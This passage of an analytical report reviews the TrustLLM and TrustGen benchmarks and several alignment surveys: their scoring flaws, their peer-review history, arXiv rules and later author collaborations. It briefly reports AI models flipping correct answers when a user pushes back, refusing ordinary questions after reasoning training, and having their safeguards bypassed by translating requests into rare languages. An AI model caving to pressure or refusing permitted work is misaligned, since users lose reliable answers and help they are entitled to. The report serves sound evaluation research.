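| Gemma-2-27B (open) | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| o1-mini | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (open) | 82.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B falls from fourth place to eleventh because it protected privacy in only 58% of cases. But Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, rises to second, so the conclusion about open language models still holds.

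It holds up less well among vision-language models, which take both images and text. The best open model there was more than 10 points behind Claude-3.5-Sonnet. The larger Llama model in this group scored 1.96 for ethics, while the smaller one scored 82.89. A gap that large looks more like a technical problem, such as answers the scoring software couldn't read, than a difference in moral judgement, though this is a guess.

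Among the eight text-to-image models tested, CogView-3-Plus scored higher overall than OpenAI's DALL-E 3, largely because it scored 92 for privacy against DALL-E 3's 63, but DALL-E 3 scored higher for safety, 94 to 71. None of the eight reached 45 for truthfulness, which here means drawing what the user asked for. They struggled most with scenes containing several objects.

Needless refusals were much rarer in TrustGen than in TrustLLM. Most language models fully refused fewer than 5% of harmless prompts, although Anthropic's Claude models refused more. Huang and colleagues call this significant progress. Some of the drop probably does reflect progress in the newer models, but TrustGen also used new prompts and a new scoring method, which could have lowered the rate too.

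Comparing scores between TrustLLM and TrustGen can be misleading, as stereotype recognition shows. The best score rose from 65.6% in TrustLLM to 91.1% in TrustGen. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, which TrustLLM tested as ChatGPT, was in both studies, and its score also rose, from 60.8% to 80.9%. OpenAI may have improved the model between the two studies, but a 20-point gain for an ageing model suggests that TrustGen's test was easier.

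### Wording, language and judges

Small changes in a prompt can produce very different results. In one TrustLLM fairness test, Sun and colleagues asked models to choose between opposing opinions, such as capitalism and socialism, and counted a refusal as fair. GPT-4 declined every time when asked for a preference and a reason, but only 5% of the time when told to answer with one letter. ChatGPT never declined to give a one-letter answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models put instructions ahead of fairness. But the models may just have been following a harmless request about format, in which case the second prompt measures obedience more than bias.

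In the conference version of TrustLLM, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that results are sensitive to prompt wording, and say they used the same clear, simple prompts for every model. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether other clear prompts would have produced the same ranking. TrustGen's variator addresses the problem better by using several wordings for each test. Huang and colleagues also concede that weaker models often fail to answer in the required format, so these models can lose points for poor instruction-following on a test of something else.

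TrustLLM ran all its tests in English, an especially important limitation for a survey that includes Chinese models. Huang and colleagues accept that the results apply only to English and may be unfair to models such as ERNIE and ChatGLM2, which developers in China built for Chinese as well. They cite research in which translating unsafe requests into less common languages got past GPT-4's safeguards, so testing in English can also make a model look safer than it is. A team with partners in China could have run the same questions in Chinese and compared the scores. For TrustGen's robustness test, the team translated some words of an English question into Chinese as a kind of noise, to see whether the model would cope.

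Using models as judges creates a different problem, because a judge may favour answers that resemble its own. ChatGPT and GPT-4 helped to score a test that also evaluated them, and GPT-4o was later used to identify refusals in TrustGen's privacy test. GPT-4o scored only 75% on privacy, which suggests that any bias towards its own answers was small. Huang and colleagues reply that models that help to write TrustGen's questions only rephrase them and don't determine the correct answers. This is a good safeguard for questions with a known answer, but scores on open-ended questions still depend on the model judging them.

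The scoring rule can affect a model's score more than the judge does. In TrustGen's privacy test, only a refusal counts as success, so a model that refuses nearly everything would get nearly full marks. In one question, a user who claims to be writing a thriller asks how a villain would gather students' private information. Many people would want a model to refuse, but some would accept a vague answer that helped with the plot.

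### Memorised tests and misleading averages

Huang and colleagues found that every language model they tested answered TrustGen's newly collected factual questions more accurately than questions from the datasets in TrustLLM. If the models had memorised the older questions, they should have done better on those. The new questions, many of them from Wikipedia, may have been easier, so this doesn't rule out memorisation. But TrustGen's own results provide little evidence of memorisation, the problem it was meant to solve.

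Generated tests also make scores harder to compare from year to year. If the questions change with every run, a higher score could come from a better model or from easier questions. A team could tell which by keeping a few secret questions the same each year, or by retesting an old model on each new set.

A model can have a high average score and still fail seriously in one area. Gemini-1.5-Pro has the highest corrected score of TrustGen's language models and one of the better scores for truthfulness. Yet when a user questioned its answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?", it changed the answer 95% of the time. Anyone using it to check facts would want to know this, but couldn't learn it from the overall score or the truthfulness score.

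TrustGen's overall robustness scores leave out the harder half of the test, the open-ended questions, and use only the questions with fixed answers. For nine language models, the services that the team used didn't allow a temperature of 0, so the models' answers to the same open-ended question varied. Huang and colleagues sensibly discarded those results, but the overall table also omits the open-ended results of the ten models that completed both halves. Llama-3.1-8B scores 90.7 in that table, although it scored 51.5 on the open-ended questions.

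A model can also score well on some measures because it is bad at the task. In one TrustLLM test, models predicted people's salaries and scored well if their predictions had no statistical link to sex or race. Oasst-12b scored best, though Sun and colleagues admit that it may have been guessing more or less at random, which would make its predictions fair by this measure but useless.

Even a perfect average score describes a model's performance only on the questions it was asked. Huang and colleagues state in the conference version that TrustLLM offers no guarantee about a model's worst behaviour. Methods that can prove such guarantees exist for much smaller systems, but they require far too much computation for large language models.

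### Which findings hold in 2026

Researchers still use TrustLLM's categories, but they increasingly treat its scores as dated. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language processing, says that benchmarks like TrustLLM assess models at a single moment. *TrustLDM* (2026), a benchmark for a newer type of language model, repeats the TrustGen team's complaint that fixed questions can leak into training data and adds that developers can use them to manipulate rankings.

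In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how quickly scores go out of date. They tested three successive versions of each of four open model families on five sets of questions, including variants of XSTest and of a stereotype dataset used in TrustLLM. Scores changed by an average of 8 points from one version to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected by chance. Nearly half of the 40 changes were for the worse. On a truthfulness test, one Qwen model scored 51.3% and its successor 24.7%.

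Fan and colleagues tested only small models, used 200 questions per test, and altered four of the five tests, so their exact figures won't apply to large commercial systems. The practical lesson probably still applies, which is that a buyer shouldn't assume a new version is as trustworthy as the last one, let alone rely on a score from 2024.

Changing a model after its release can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) used TrustLLM's dimensions to study "pruning", which removes part of a model to make it cheaper to run. One method cut a Gemma model's overall score from 64% to 54%. Another cut it only to 61%, but a 10-point gain in fairness had offset nearly half of the combined decline in ethics, privacy and robustness.

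TrustLLM's finding that capability and trustworthiness rise together now looks doubtful. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary open models with versions given extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 50% to 71%, but training on written-out reasoning raised the average toxicity score from 18% to 42%, and a different training method cut the safety score from 80% to 20%.

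These results don't necessarily contradict TrustLLM's. Sun and colleagues compared different models, and the more capable ones often came from companies that had also spent more on safety. Kini and colleagues compared models before and after a change that improved only reasoning, which is a better test of whether capability itself makes models more trustworthy. Their summary chart makes the damage look somewhat worse than it was, because it combines results from different training methods, and no single method did so badly on everything. OpenAI's reasoning models did well in TrustGen, with safety scores of about 96, so the damage seems avoidable when a developer also trains for safety.

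Needless refusal also persists. In the same study, models trained on written-out reasoning refused 83% of ordinary questions about right and wrong, up from 0.5%. XSTest is still a standard measure of needless refusal. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) uses it more than two years after TrustLLM did, and developers have had ample opportunity to train on its prompts in that time.

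Newer benchmarks still use models to judge other models. In *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), which covers mental health conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores 12 models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.1. The concern that judges favour related models therefore applies to these benchmarks as much as to TrustLLM.

The gap between open and proprietary models is the hardest finding to update. The studies by Fan, Kini and their colleagues tested only open models, and there appears to be no rerun of TrustLLM or TrustGen on the leading commercial models of late 2026. TrustGen's evidence that the best open language models had caught up is nearly two years old, and later results give good reason to expect that the scores of both groups have changed.

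## Review, publication and keeping the survey current

Researchers usually read a survey as a preprint, well before it passes peer review, in which independent experts advise on whether to publish it. The time between preprint and acceptance varies widely, even among the large surveys discussed here.

| Work | Preprint | Peer-reviewed version | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment survey | 30 October 2023 | *ACM Computing Surveys*, online 21 November 2025 | Almost 25 months |
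| TrustLLM | January 2024 | ICML conference, July 2024 | About 6 months |
| *Safety at Scale* | February 2025 | Journal, September 2025 | About 7 months |
| TrustGen | February 2025 | ICLR conference, April 2026 | About 14 months |

### The alignment survey from preprint to journal

Ji and colleagues kept revising the alignment survey after posting it. Its arXiv record describes it as continually updated and mentions new material on weak-to-strong generalization, the study of whether a weaker model can usefully supervise a stronger one. OpenAI published its main paper on that idea in December 2023, about six weeks after the survey first appeared. Later versions also cite research from 2024 on deceptive behaviour that persists after safety training.

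The abstract's tone also changed. The first version quoted a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A later English version says only that the risks from misalignment grow as AI systems become more capable. The short Chinese paper that Ji and colleagues published in July 2024 still refers to the extinction statement, so its abstract seems to follow the early English one.

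The preprint, *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, became *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey* in the journal. The journal article is also much shorter, at 38 pages, and ACM's page counts normally include the bibliography. The arXiv record lists 58 pages without the bibliography, and 801 references. The page layouts differ, so these counts don't show exactly how much text the team cut, but an article of that length can't discuss all of the preprint's sources in the same detail. The preprint is still the better starting point for finding research on a narrow topic, but readers who need a peer-reviewed source can cite the article.

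In the 25 months between the preprint and the journal version, the European Union's AI Act became law, which matters for the survey's governance chapter, and OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length before answering. TrustLLM did not exist when the preprint appeared, but by the time the journal published the survey, TrustLLM had been presented at a conference and its successor had been out for nine months. The preprint's conclusion includes a warning that material in this field can become outdated "after merely a few years".

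The delay did little harm to most readers, who could meanwhile download the preprint for free. It probably mattered more to the students who wrote much of the survey, since a journal article generally counts for more than a preprint in an application. Hantao Lou, a second-year undergraduate when the preprint came out, would have been in fourth year when the article appeared.

The 25 months include the time the team took to submit, shorten and revise the paper, so they don't show how slow the reviewers were. *Safety at Scale* has twice as many authors as the alignment survey's early versions but reached a journal in about seven months, so a large joint survey doesn't have to take two years.

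### Comments from outside the team

Outside readers commented on the alignment survey long before a journal accepted it. Ji and colleagues thank eight people for feedback, several of whom were well placed to find mistakes. Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how machines can learn people's preferences from their behaviour. A few months earlier, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had led a long review of the weaknesses of reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the survey's main subjects.

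Three of the eight were less independent. Yingshan Lei had co-written the first version, and David Krueger and Alan Chan had written a 2023 paper with the survey's two Cambridge authors. The other five had no obvious tie to the team.

Readers like these can be more useful than a journal's reviewers, because the authors can choose a specialist for each chapter. But these readers can't stop publication, and the authors can ignore their comments. It isn't clear from the acknowledgement which chapters each person read or what they objected to. Dragan's name on the list is therefore evidence that Dragan commented on the survey, but not that Dragan agreed with it.

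The team's request for corrections on LessWrong seems to have produced less. One reader called the survey "pretty good" and "a grab bag of things", and praised its explanations of scalable oversight. Another posted a link to a web version. Neither pointed out an error or a missing reference, though others may have e-mailed corrections, as the survey's GitHub page invited them to do.

### TrustLLM as a position paper

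TrustLLM was accepted much faster. Sun and colleagues released its data and code on 12 January 2024 and announced on 2 May, less than four months later, that ICML had accepted the paper. Conferences decide by a fixed date, whereas a journal can ask for repeated revisions.

ICML accepted TrustLLM as a position paper, a category the conference introduced that year for papers that argue for a point of view. The paper is an odd fit because the abstract of its conference version mostly describes principles, datasets and the results of testing 16 models. The abstract comes closest to an argument at the end, where Huang and colleagues call for openness about the technology behind trustworthy models and for an alliance of companies, universities and open-source developers. The label may have been the best one available for a paper that was part survey and part experiment, but the team hasn't explained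 the choice.

The category affects what reviewers look for. A reviewer of a position paper might reasonably ask whether the argument is interesting and well supported, and spend less time checking each score. TrustLLM's length also made thorough checking harder. It fills 105 pages of the proceedings, but ICML limited the main text to eight pages at submission and didn't require reviewers to read the appendices.

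TrustLLM passed review at ICML with at least one error, a wrong refusal rate for Llama2-7b that a careful reader could have quickly caught using the preprint's detailed results. Its acceptance strongly suggests that experts thought it worth publishing, but is only weak evidence that anyone checked all its numbers.

The alignment survey was easier to review in one respect, because one person can read 38 pages closely. But a survey without experiments has few numbers to check. Its most likely faults are a misdescribed paper or an important omission, and reviewers will notice those mainly in the parts of the field they know.

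The TrustGen team split its material between two publications. *TRUSTEVAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) described the software in 15 pages at NAACL, a language processing conference, in April 2025. The main study, *TrustGen* (2026), followed a year later at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Its subtitle describes a platform for "dynamic benchmarking", whereas the preprint's title listed guidelines, assessment and perspective. The team may have emphasized the benchmark because reviewers can judge one more easily than a 230-page mixture of guidelines, tests and essays. Anyone who wants to cite TrustGen's ranking should use the conference version and check whether it corrects the incorrect privacy scores in the preprint's summary table.

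### Promises of continual updating

All three teams promised or implied that they would keep their work current. Ji and colleagues write that their survey needs "continual maintenance and updates", and they say in the abstract that they continually update a website with tutorials, collections of papers and blog posts. The TrustLLM team offered a public leaderboard where developers could submit new results. The TrustGen team's main claim for its tests was that they would not go out of date.

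| Resource | Latest dated change found |
|---|---|
| Alignment survey, text | November 2025 (journal version) |
| Alignment survey, GitHub page | 2 November 2023 |
| Alignment survey, website | None |
| TrustLLM, test data | 20 March 2024 |
| TrustLLM, leaderboard | 12 January 2024 (launch) |
| TrustLLM, code | 24 June 2025 |
| TrustGen, toolkit | Spring 2025 |

Ji and colleagues maintained the text much better than the GitHub page, which they left alone almost from the start. The page, *AlignmentSurvey* (PKU-Alignment, 2023), is on the Peking University group's account and was meant to be "an open platform for communication" with readers, but in May 2025 it had no open questions or error reports. It lists 15 changes in all.

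This is less serious than it looks, because the team told visitors to use the website and the preprint instead. The team did update the preprint, which includes references from 2024. No dated list of changes to the website has turned up, so it is unclear whether the team kept its promise to update the site, or for how long.

Sun and colleagues recorded five new versions of the TrustLLM software between 20 January and 23 April 2024. The last of these added Llama 3, Mixtral and two newer models in the GLM family from China. In July 2024 they added support for UniGen, a tool that generates new test questions. They recorded nothing further until February 2025, when they referred users to TrustGen. By then people had downloaded the software more than 9,000 times.

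Sun and colleagues last changed the code on 24 June 2025 and had made no further changes by mid-June 2026. They last updated the test data in March 2024.

The leaderboard has the weakest record of updates. Its only entry in the project's log is for its launch, so it is unclear from the log whether the models added to the software in April 2024 ever appeared in the rankings. It is safest for a buyer to treat the leaderboard as a record of models from early 2024 unless each score has a later date beside it.

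TrustLLM's list of planned improvements is also out of date. It still includes support for UniGen, which the team finished in July 2024, according to the log. The list also includes testing answers in Chinese, which would have made up for the English-only tests, but there is no sign in the log that the team did this.

TrustGen's generated questions were supposed to reduce this upkeep. Its website, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundational Models*, has leaderboards for three kinds of model but no date for their last update.

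Development of the software has slowed too. RepositoryStats' *TrustGen / TrustEval-toolkit* counted 183 changes between December 2024 and spring 2025. A version under the name Trustgen has 186, which suggests that very little work has been done since, although it is uncertain whether the same team runs that account. New questions solve only part of the problem, because somebody still has to connect the software to new models, replace the models that act as judges when companies withdraw them, and pay for the tests.

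In both TrustLLM and TrustGen, most of the recorded work came in the months around publication. Students have little incentive to repair an old benchmark, since a new one does much more for their CVs. The people who know the code best soon graduate or start another project, and universities rarely employ anyone to take over. A team that wants its survey to last could name a maintainer with a budget, or it could print a date after which readers should no longer rely on the survey. None of these teams printed such a date, though doing so costs nothing.

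### arXiv's rules on reviews

Posting a survey on arXiv before peer review has become harder. On 31 October 2025, two years after the alignment survey appeared, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would expect review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission. Authors have to supply proof, and moderators will probably reject papers without it. Workshop review, which is usually lighter, generally isn't enough.

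arXiv presented this as a change of practice rather than policy. Reviews and position papers had never been among the types of paper it officially accepted, but moderators used to let good ones through. In the past there were few of them, often by senior researchers whom publications such as *ACM Computing Surveys* had invited to write. By 2025 the section was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, and arXiv said that most were little more than annotated lists of references. Its moderators are volunteers who check whether a paper belongs on the site, and they had no time to sort the good reviews from the bad.

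Under this rule, the alignment survey would probably have had to stay off arXiv until the journal accepted it, which could have taken most of two years. The team could still have posted the text on its own website, but a survey there can be changed or removed without any public record. Many researchers also look for new papers on arXiv, and it keeps every version with its date, so outsiders can see how the survey's text and authors changed.

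The rule's effect on TrustLLM is harder to predict. Its preprint reported new experiments, so moderators might have treated it as ordinary research, but ICML accepted it as a position paper, and position papers are also restricted. TrustGen would have had a stronger case as research because it introduced a new system for generating tests. The rule may therefore encourage teams to add experiments to their surveys, whether or not the experiments are useful.

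It also has not kept every new survey off the site. Chen and colleagues posted *AI Deception* in November 2025, within a month of the announcement. They may have supplied proof of peer review, or the moderators may have decided that the paper wasn't a review article.

A year later, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, October 2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv called the limit a stopgap.

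This hardly affects a big survey, since only one of its dozens of authors has to submit it. It could matter more to a student who handles submissions for a whole laboratory and has to choose between a survey and two research papers. The limit applies to papers, so a team can presumably still revise an old survey without using up its allowance. If so, the two rules together favour teams that already have a preprint on the site, since they can update it while a newcomer has to wait for a journal.

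The limit did not reduce total submissions at first. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (*Times Higher Education*, November 2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October. One month is too short to judge the limit, and submissions might have risen further without it.

### Too many surveys

The best-known complaint about surveys is the position paper *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare the large number of surveys to a cyberattack that disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. They argue that language models can quickly produce surveys that used to take experts a long time to write. These surveys often look comprehensive but repeat one another, and some contain invented claims or references. Researchers then waste time on bad surveys and begin to distrust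 good ones.

Lin and colleagues would allow AI in survey writing, but they ask authors to disclose how they used it and want experts to remain responsible for the text. They also propose "dynamic live surveys", which a community would maintain together, with software suggesting updates and people deciding what to keep. This would avoid a new survey on the same subject every few months. But it depends on people continuing to do the work, and discussion stopped after two days on the alignment survey's GitHub page, which had invited this kind of exchange.

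Others propose automating the writing of surveys. *AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which language models find papers, draft sections and combine them into a survey. It argues that fields such as AI now produce more papers than people can read and summarise in time, which is a fair description of the problem that led these teams to recruit dozens of authors. A survey that software can rebuild every month would also avoid a 25-month wait. But somebody who knows the field still has to check the result, and a team that produces a survey in an afternoon has little reason to spend weeks verifying it.

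Ji and colleagues argue that alignment is hard for newcomers to enter because it is a collection of very different lines of research with a shared goal, and that well-organised surveys lower the barrier. The LessWrong reader who praised the explanations of scalable oversight evidently found such a survey useful. The argument supports having a good survey of each field, but not necessarily a fifth or a tenth.

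There is no evidence that language models wrote any of the seven large surveys discussed here, and the earliest appeared before most of the tools that Lin and colleagues worry about. The surveys can still add to the repetition. Wang and colleagues found 25 earlier surveys to compare with their full-stack survey, and several of the seven cover jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination again. A new survey can be worth writing if it covers recent work or corrects an earlier survey. But if teams could earn as much credit for updating an existing survey as for writing a new one, the field would probably need fewer new surveys.

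## Judging whether a lasting partnership followed

Few people kept maintaining these surveys, but some co-authors later wrote other papers together. Their later papers, careers and funding help show whether a survey started a lasting partnership.

### A graded test

"Partnership" can mean anything from two names on one paper to a shared laboratory, so it helps to grade the evidence.

| Grade | Evidence required |
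|---|---|
| 1 | One paper with authors from both sides |
| 2 | People from both sides publish together again |
| 3 | At least a third of the team, including people from both sides, take on a second project |
| 4 | Institutions on both sides share a grant, a laboratory or an exchange programme |

The grades roughly measure how well a tie would survive one person leaving. Two co-authors stop working together when either loses interest, but a successor can take over a shared laboratory. A higher grade doesn't guarantee better research, since universities can sign an exchange agreement that produces no research.

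The threshold of one third is arbitrary, and both main teams would miss a threshold of one half. A later version of the same survey doesn't count as a second project, so neither the alignment survey's journal article nor TrustLLM's conference paper qualifies.

A count of partnerships that followed a survey has to exclude collaborations that began before it. Stephen McAleer and Yaodong Yang, for example, had already worked together on a 2021 paper by Feng, Slumbers and colleagues. If the two had published together again in 2024, their earlier collaboration would have explained it at least as well as the survey. Papers that appear within a few months of a survey are also doubtful evidence, because their authors may have started them before the survey came out.

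Researchers sometimes move between Chinese and Western universities. The fairest method is to classify each author by whether they worked at a Chinese or Western university when they wrote the survey, and then check where they worked when they published again.

### What became of the alignment survey's Western authors

Five authors of the journal version were at Western universities. The table leaves out later versions of the survey itself.

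| Author and university | Later posts | Later work with the survey's Peking University authors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhonghao He, Cambridge | Remote research posts at three American universities | Three papers with Tianyi Qiu in 2025 |
| Yawen Duan, Cambridge | Concordia AI, then Safe AI Forum and a doctorate at Oxford | *AI Deception* |
| Lukas Vierling, Oxford | Still at Oxford in November 2025 | *AI Deception* |
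| Stephen McAleer, Carnegie Mellon | OpenAI, then Anthropic | None found |
| Aidan O'Gara, Southern California | Longview Philanthropy | None found |

The strongest tie is between Zhonghao He and Qiu, one of the survey's four co-first authors. ML Anthology's bibliography page *He, Zhonghao* lists three papers by the pair in 2025, two of them at leading machine learning conferences. No joint paper from before the survey has turned up. In a CV from the second half of that year, Zhonghao He (2025) puts an asterisk beside both names on all three papers, which usually means equal contribution.

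These papers also share an interest in how existing beliefs are reinforced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines whether people and language models, learning from each other in a loop, could entrench existing beliefs. In one early experiment, simulated users consulted a language model and then updated a shared store of knowledge. Beliefs locked in while the store was cut off at its first 100 items, but the researchers reported that the effect vanished when they removed that limit. Another of the three papers measures confirmation bias in a model's reasoning. According to Manifund's *Tianyi (Alex) Qiu*, Qiu was already working on the danger that AI could freeze human values too early.

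In October 2024 the two founded a research project called Prevail, but by then they were working mostly with Western people and institutions. In a CV from January 2025, Zhonghao He places Prevail's first part in Cambridge and Berkeley, gives Qiu's affiliation as an AI safety centre at Berkeley, and names a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as an adviser. Their papers had senior authors at the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon. Qiu later became a fellow at Anthropic, based in London, and Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu* describes Qiu as a former member of the Peking University team.

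Qiu still had some ties to Beijing. *AI Deception*, by Chen and colleagues, lists an Alex Qiu, almost certainly the same person, at both Peking University and Anthropic. The pair reach grade 2 because they came from opposite sides of the survey and kept publishing together. But the partnership is between two people, and Yang's laboratory seems to have had little to do with it.

Zhonghao He's CV also lists work with Yang at Cambridge from December 2023 onwards. The most likely result of that work is a 2024 paper on interpretability whose authors include a "Y. Yang". Many researchers fit that description, so the paper doesn't count without a full name. The bibliography *Zhonghao He* lists two more papers by him from early 2026, but not their co-authors.

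*AI Deception*, Duan's second paper with the Peking University group, lists his affiliation as Concordia AI in Beijing instead of Cambridge. At Concordia he led work on a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, written with Shanghai AI Lab. He then joined Safe AI Forum to work on international coordination, "particularly between China and the wider research community", as the Future of Life Institute puts it. Of the five, Duan is the only one known to have made Chinese-Western cooperation a full-time job. But little of that can be credited to the survey, since he may have been working for Concordia before it came out.

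Vierling's two papers with the Peking University group are evidence of one period of work with it, not of a return to it. He joined the alignment survey after February 2024, and its journal version and *AI Deception* both came out in November 2025. He may have joined the survey through the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where he had been an exchange student and two of the survey's other authors worked.

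McAleer left for industry. *Stephen McAleer*, a profile from the AI safety training programme MATS, lists him at Anthropic, although the biography below still has him at OpenAI. He and Qiu, who came from opposite sides of the collaboration, both have posts or fellowships at the same American company, but no joint work there has come to light. The survey was a small part of McAleer's output. Another bibliography, *Stephen McAleer*, counts at least 51 papers by him between 2018 and 2024.

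O'Gara is the most surprising absence from *AI Deception*'s author list. In August 2023, he and four others, including Park and Goldstein, published an earlier survey of the same subject, *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, which Chen and colleagues cite. He had also already written a survey with the Peking University team, so he was an obvious person to invite. Perhaps the team did invite him and he was too busy, but his absence suggests that the tie was not close.

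### Peking University authors on Western projects

A partnership should work in both directions, and one case suggests that this one did for a while. Zhaowei Zhang of Peking University, the tenth author of the alignment survey, also worked on *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda led from Cambridge with David Krueger as last author. It sets out 18 unsolved problems and more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a doctoral thesis. Zhang is one of 14 people credited with a major contribution, and the only one of the 42 authors at a Chinese university.

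That makes the agenda a joint survey by the usual test, though the balance is reversed, with one Chinese name among many Western ones. Zhang's mark means that Zhang was not included merely as a courtesy. Krueger, Alan Chan and Stephen Casper, whom Ji and colleagues thank for comments on the alignment survey, also co-wrote the agenda, so the two projects drew on some of the same people.

The agenda is hard to attribute to the survey because it appeared in April 2024, less than six months after the survey, and a 42-author document of more than 100 pages takes months to write. Zhang may have joined through contacts made during the survey, or both projects may have come from the same earlier contact between Krueger's laboratory and Yang's. No later paper by Zhang with the Cambridge group has turned up. Krueger has since left Cambridge, according to *David Krueger*, a profile from the Canadian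 research organisation CIFAR. His departure removes the main reason to expect another joint project there.

### *AI Deception* as a second project

*AI Deception* is the best candidate for grade 3. Its two project leads, Boyuan Chen and Jiaming Ji, were co-first authors of the alignment survey, and Yang is again the corresponding author. Chen and colleagues also reuse the older survey's design. They organise the research into a two-part "deception cycle", covering how deception arises and how to detect and reduce it, much as the alignment survey paired training with checking. They also offer a website that they will keep up to date, as in the alignment survey.

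A page inside the paper lists the authors' institutions, which settles that the survey is joint. Comparing its 58 names with the journal version's authors on dblp gives 14 matches:

| Affiliation in the alignment survey's journal version | Authors | Also on *AI Deception* |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 18 | 9 |
| Western universities | 5 | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 |
| All | 29 | 14 |

The 48% overlap is well above the threshold. The Western authors also returned at nearly the same rate as those from Peking University, but there were only five of them, so one more or one fewer returning would have changed their rate by 20 percentage points. The result is weaker with the February 2024 version as the starting point. Twelve of its 24 authors returned, but only one of the four at Western universities did: Duan, who was by then at Concordia.

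The Peking University group kept working with Western universities, but mostly with different people. *AI Deception* has eight authors at Western universities, and seven of them were not on the alignment survey. One of the newcomers, Jinzhou Wu of Cornell, is among the team's seven core members, whereas Peking University authors held all the equivalent positions on the alignment survey. The Western share of all authors barely changed, from 17% on the alignment survey to 14% on *AI Deception*.

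Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and Southern California have no authors on the new list. Oxford has three: Vierling and two senior advisers, Robert Trager and Philip Torr. Torr also advised on the Cambridge agenda that Zhang contributed to. If any Western university is building a lasting partnership with Yang's group, it is probably Oxford, though three names on a list of 58 are weak evidence.

The intermediary organisations stayed involved more consistently than the universities. Brian Tse of Concordia returned along with Duan, and two people from Safe AI Forum joined them. A professor can leave a field or move to a company, but these organisations exist partly to keep Chinese and Western researchers in contact, so they have a reason to stay involved between papers.

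The alignment survey doesn't reach grade 4. There is no known joint laboratory, grant or exchange programme between Peking University and any of the survey's Western universities. The closest link is Yang's visiting post at King's College London, which Peking University's staff page lists without a date, but nobody from King's worked on the survey. Ji was a visiting scholar in Hong Kong, which counts as neither Chinese nor Western here.

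### How much of the TrustLLM team returned

In two separate counts, 26 of TrustGen's 66 authors had also worked on TrustLLM, though the figure depends on which version of TrustLLM is used. It comes from searching TrustGen's first page for each of the 71 names on the conference version by Huang and colleagues, and comparing institutions when a name was common enough to belong to two people.

| Role on TrustLLM, conference version | Authors | Also on TrustGen |
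|---|---|---|
| Students who visited Lehigh | 5 | 5 |
| Other main contributors | 11 | 2 |
| All other authors | 55 | 19 |
| All | 71 | 26 |

Of the 67 names that Sun and colleagues listed in January 2024, 25 also appear on TrustGen. The count rises to 26 with the paper's later author list, which added Yuan Li. Most of the shared names seem to refer to the same people. Xiang Li is at Massachusetts General Hospital on both papers, and Yue Zhao is at the University of Southern California on both. Haoran Wang and Kai Shu moved together from the Illinois Institute of Technology to Emory University. Yuan Li is the weakest match because TrustGen gives no sign of the earlier post at Cambridge, though the name appears among the same group of students. Without Yuan Li, the count would be 25 with either list.

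The 26 people who came back are 37% of the TrustLLM team, which is enough for grade 3. The visiting students became the core of the team. All five came back, compared with two of the other 11 main contributors (Lichao Sun and Haoran Wang) and about a third of everyone else.

Some of these ties are older than TrustLLM. Six of the 26, including Sun, Yue Huang and three of the other visitors, had already written the *MetaTool* benchmark together, so TrustLLM could have brought at most 20 people into the group. The project also seems to have led at least one helper to become an author. Huang and colleagues thank Bo Li of the University of Chicago for feedback on TrustLLM, and Bo Li co-wrote TrustGen a year later.

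Whether TrustGen counts as Chinese-Western cooperation depends mainly on Chujie Gao. Gao's degree at Sichuan University runs until 2026, so Gao was apparently still enrolled there while co-leading the project. If so, TrustGen is joint through its individual members, as TrustLLM is, and the team reaches grade 3 in that limited sense. The team falls well short of grade 4, since no agreement between Sichuan and an American university has been found.

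### Yue Huang's move to Notre Dame

Huang finished at Sichuan University in 2024 and then began a doctorate at Notre Dame under Xiangliang Zhang, a senior author of TrustLLM. They were later both corresponding authors on TrustGen. Their collaboration is probably the most lasting one that TrustLLM produced, since a US doctorate usually takes about five years. There is no sign that they had worked together before TrustLLM.

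All the posts on Huang's CV since then are with American institutions: an internship at a laboratory run by IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a research post at Cornell, and an internship at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2026. The two surveys also seem to have led to speaking opportunities. In 2025 Huang spoke at the University of Southern California, in a course taught by Jieyu Zhao, and at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where Heng Ji was one of the hosts. Zhao and Ji both co-wrote TrustLLM and TrustGen.

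Huang also lists five conference tutorials between November 2025 and January 2026, four of them on trustworthy or responsible models, and helped to organise a workshop on the same theme at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Tutorials like these normally have several presenters, so other members of the TrustGen team may well have taken part, but the CV doesn't name any. The tutorials show that work on the subject continued after the paper, but they are not evidence that a Chinese partner was involved.

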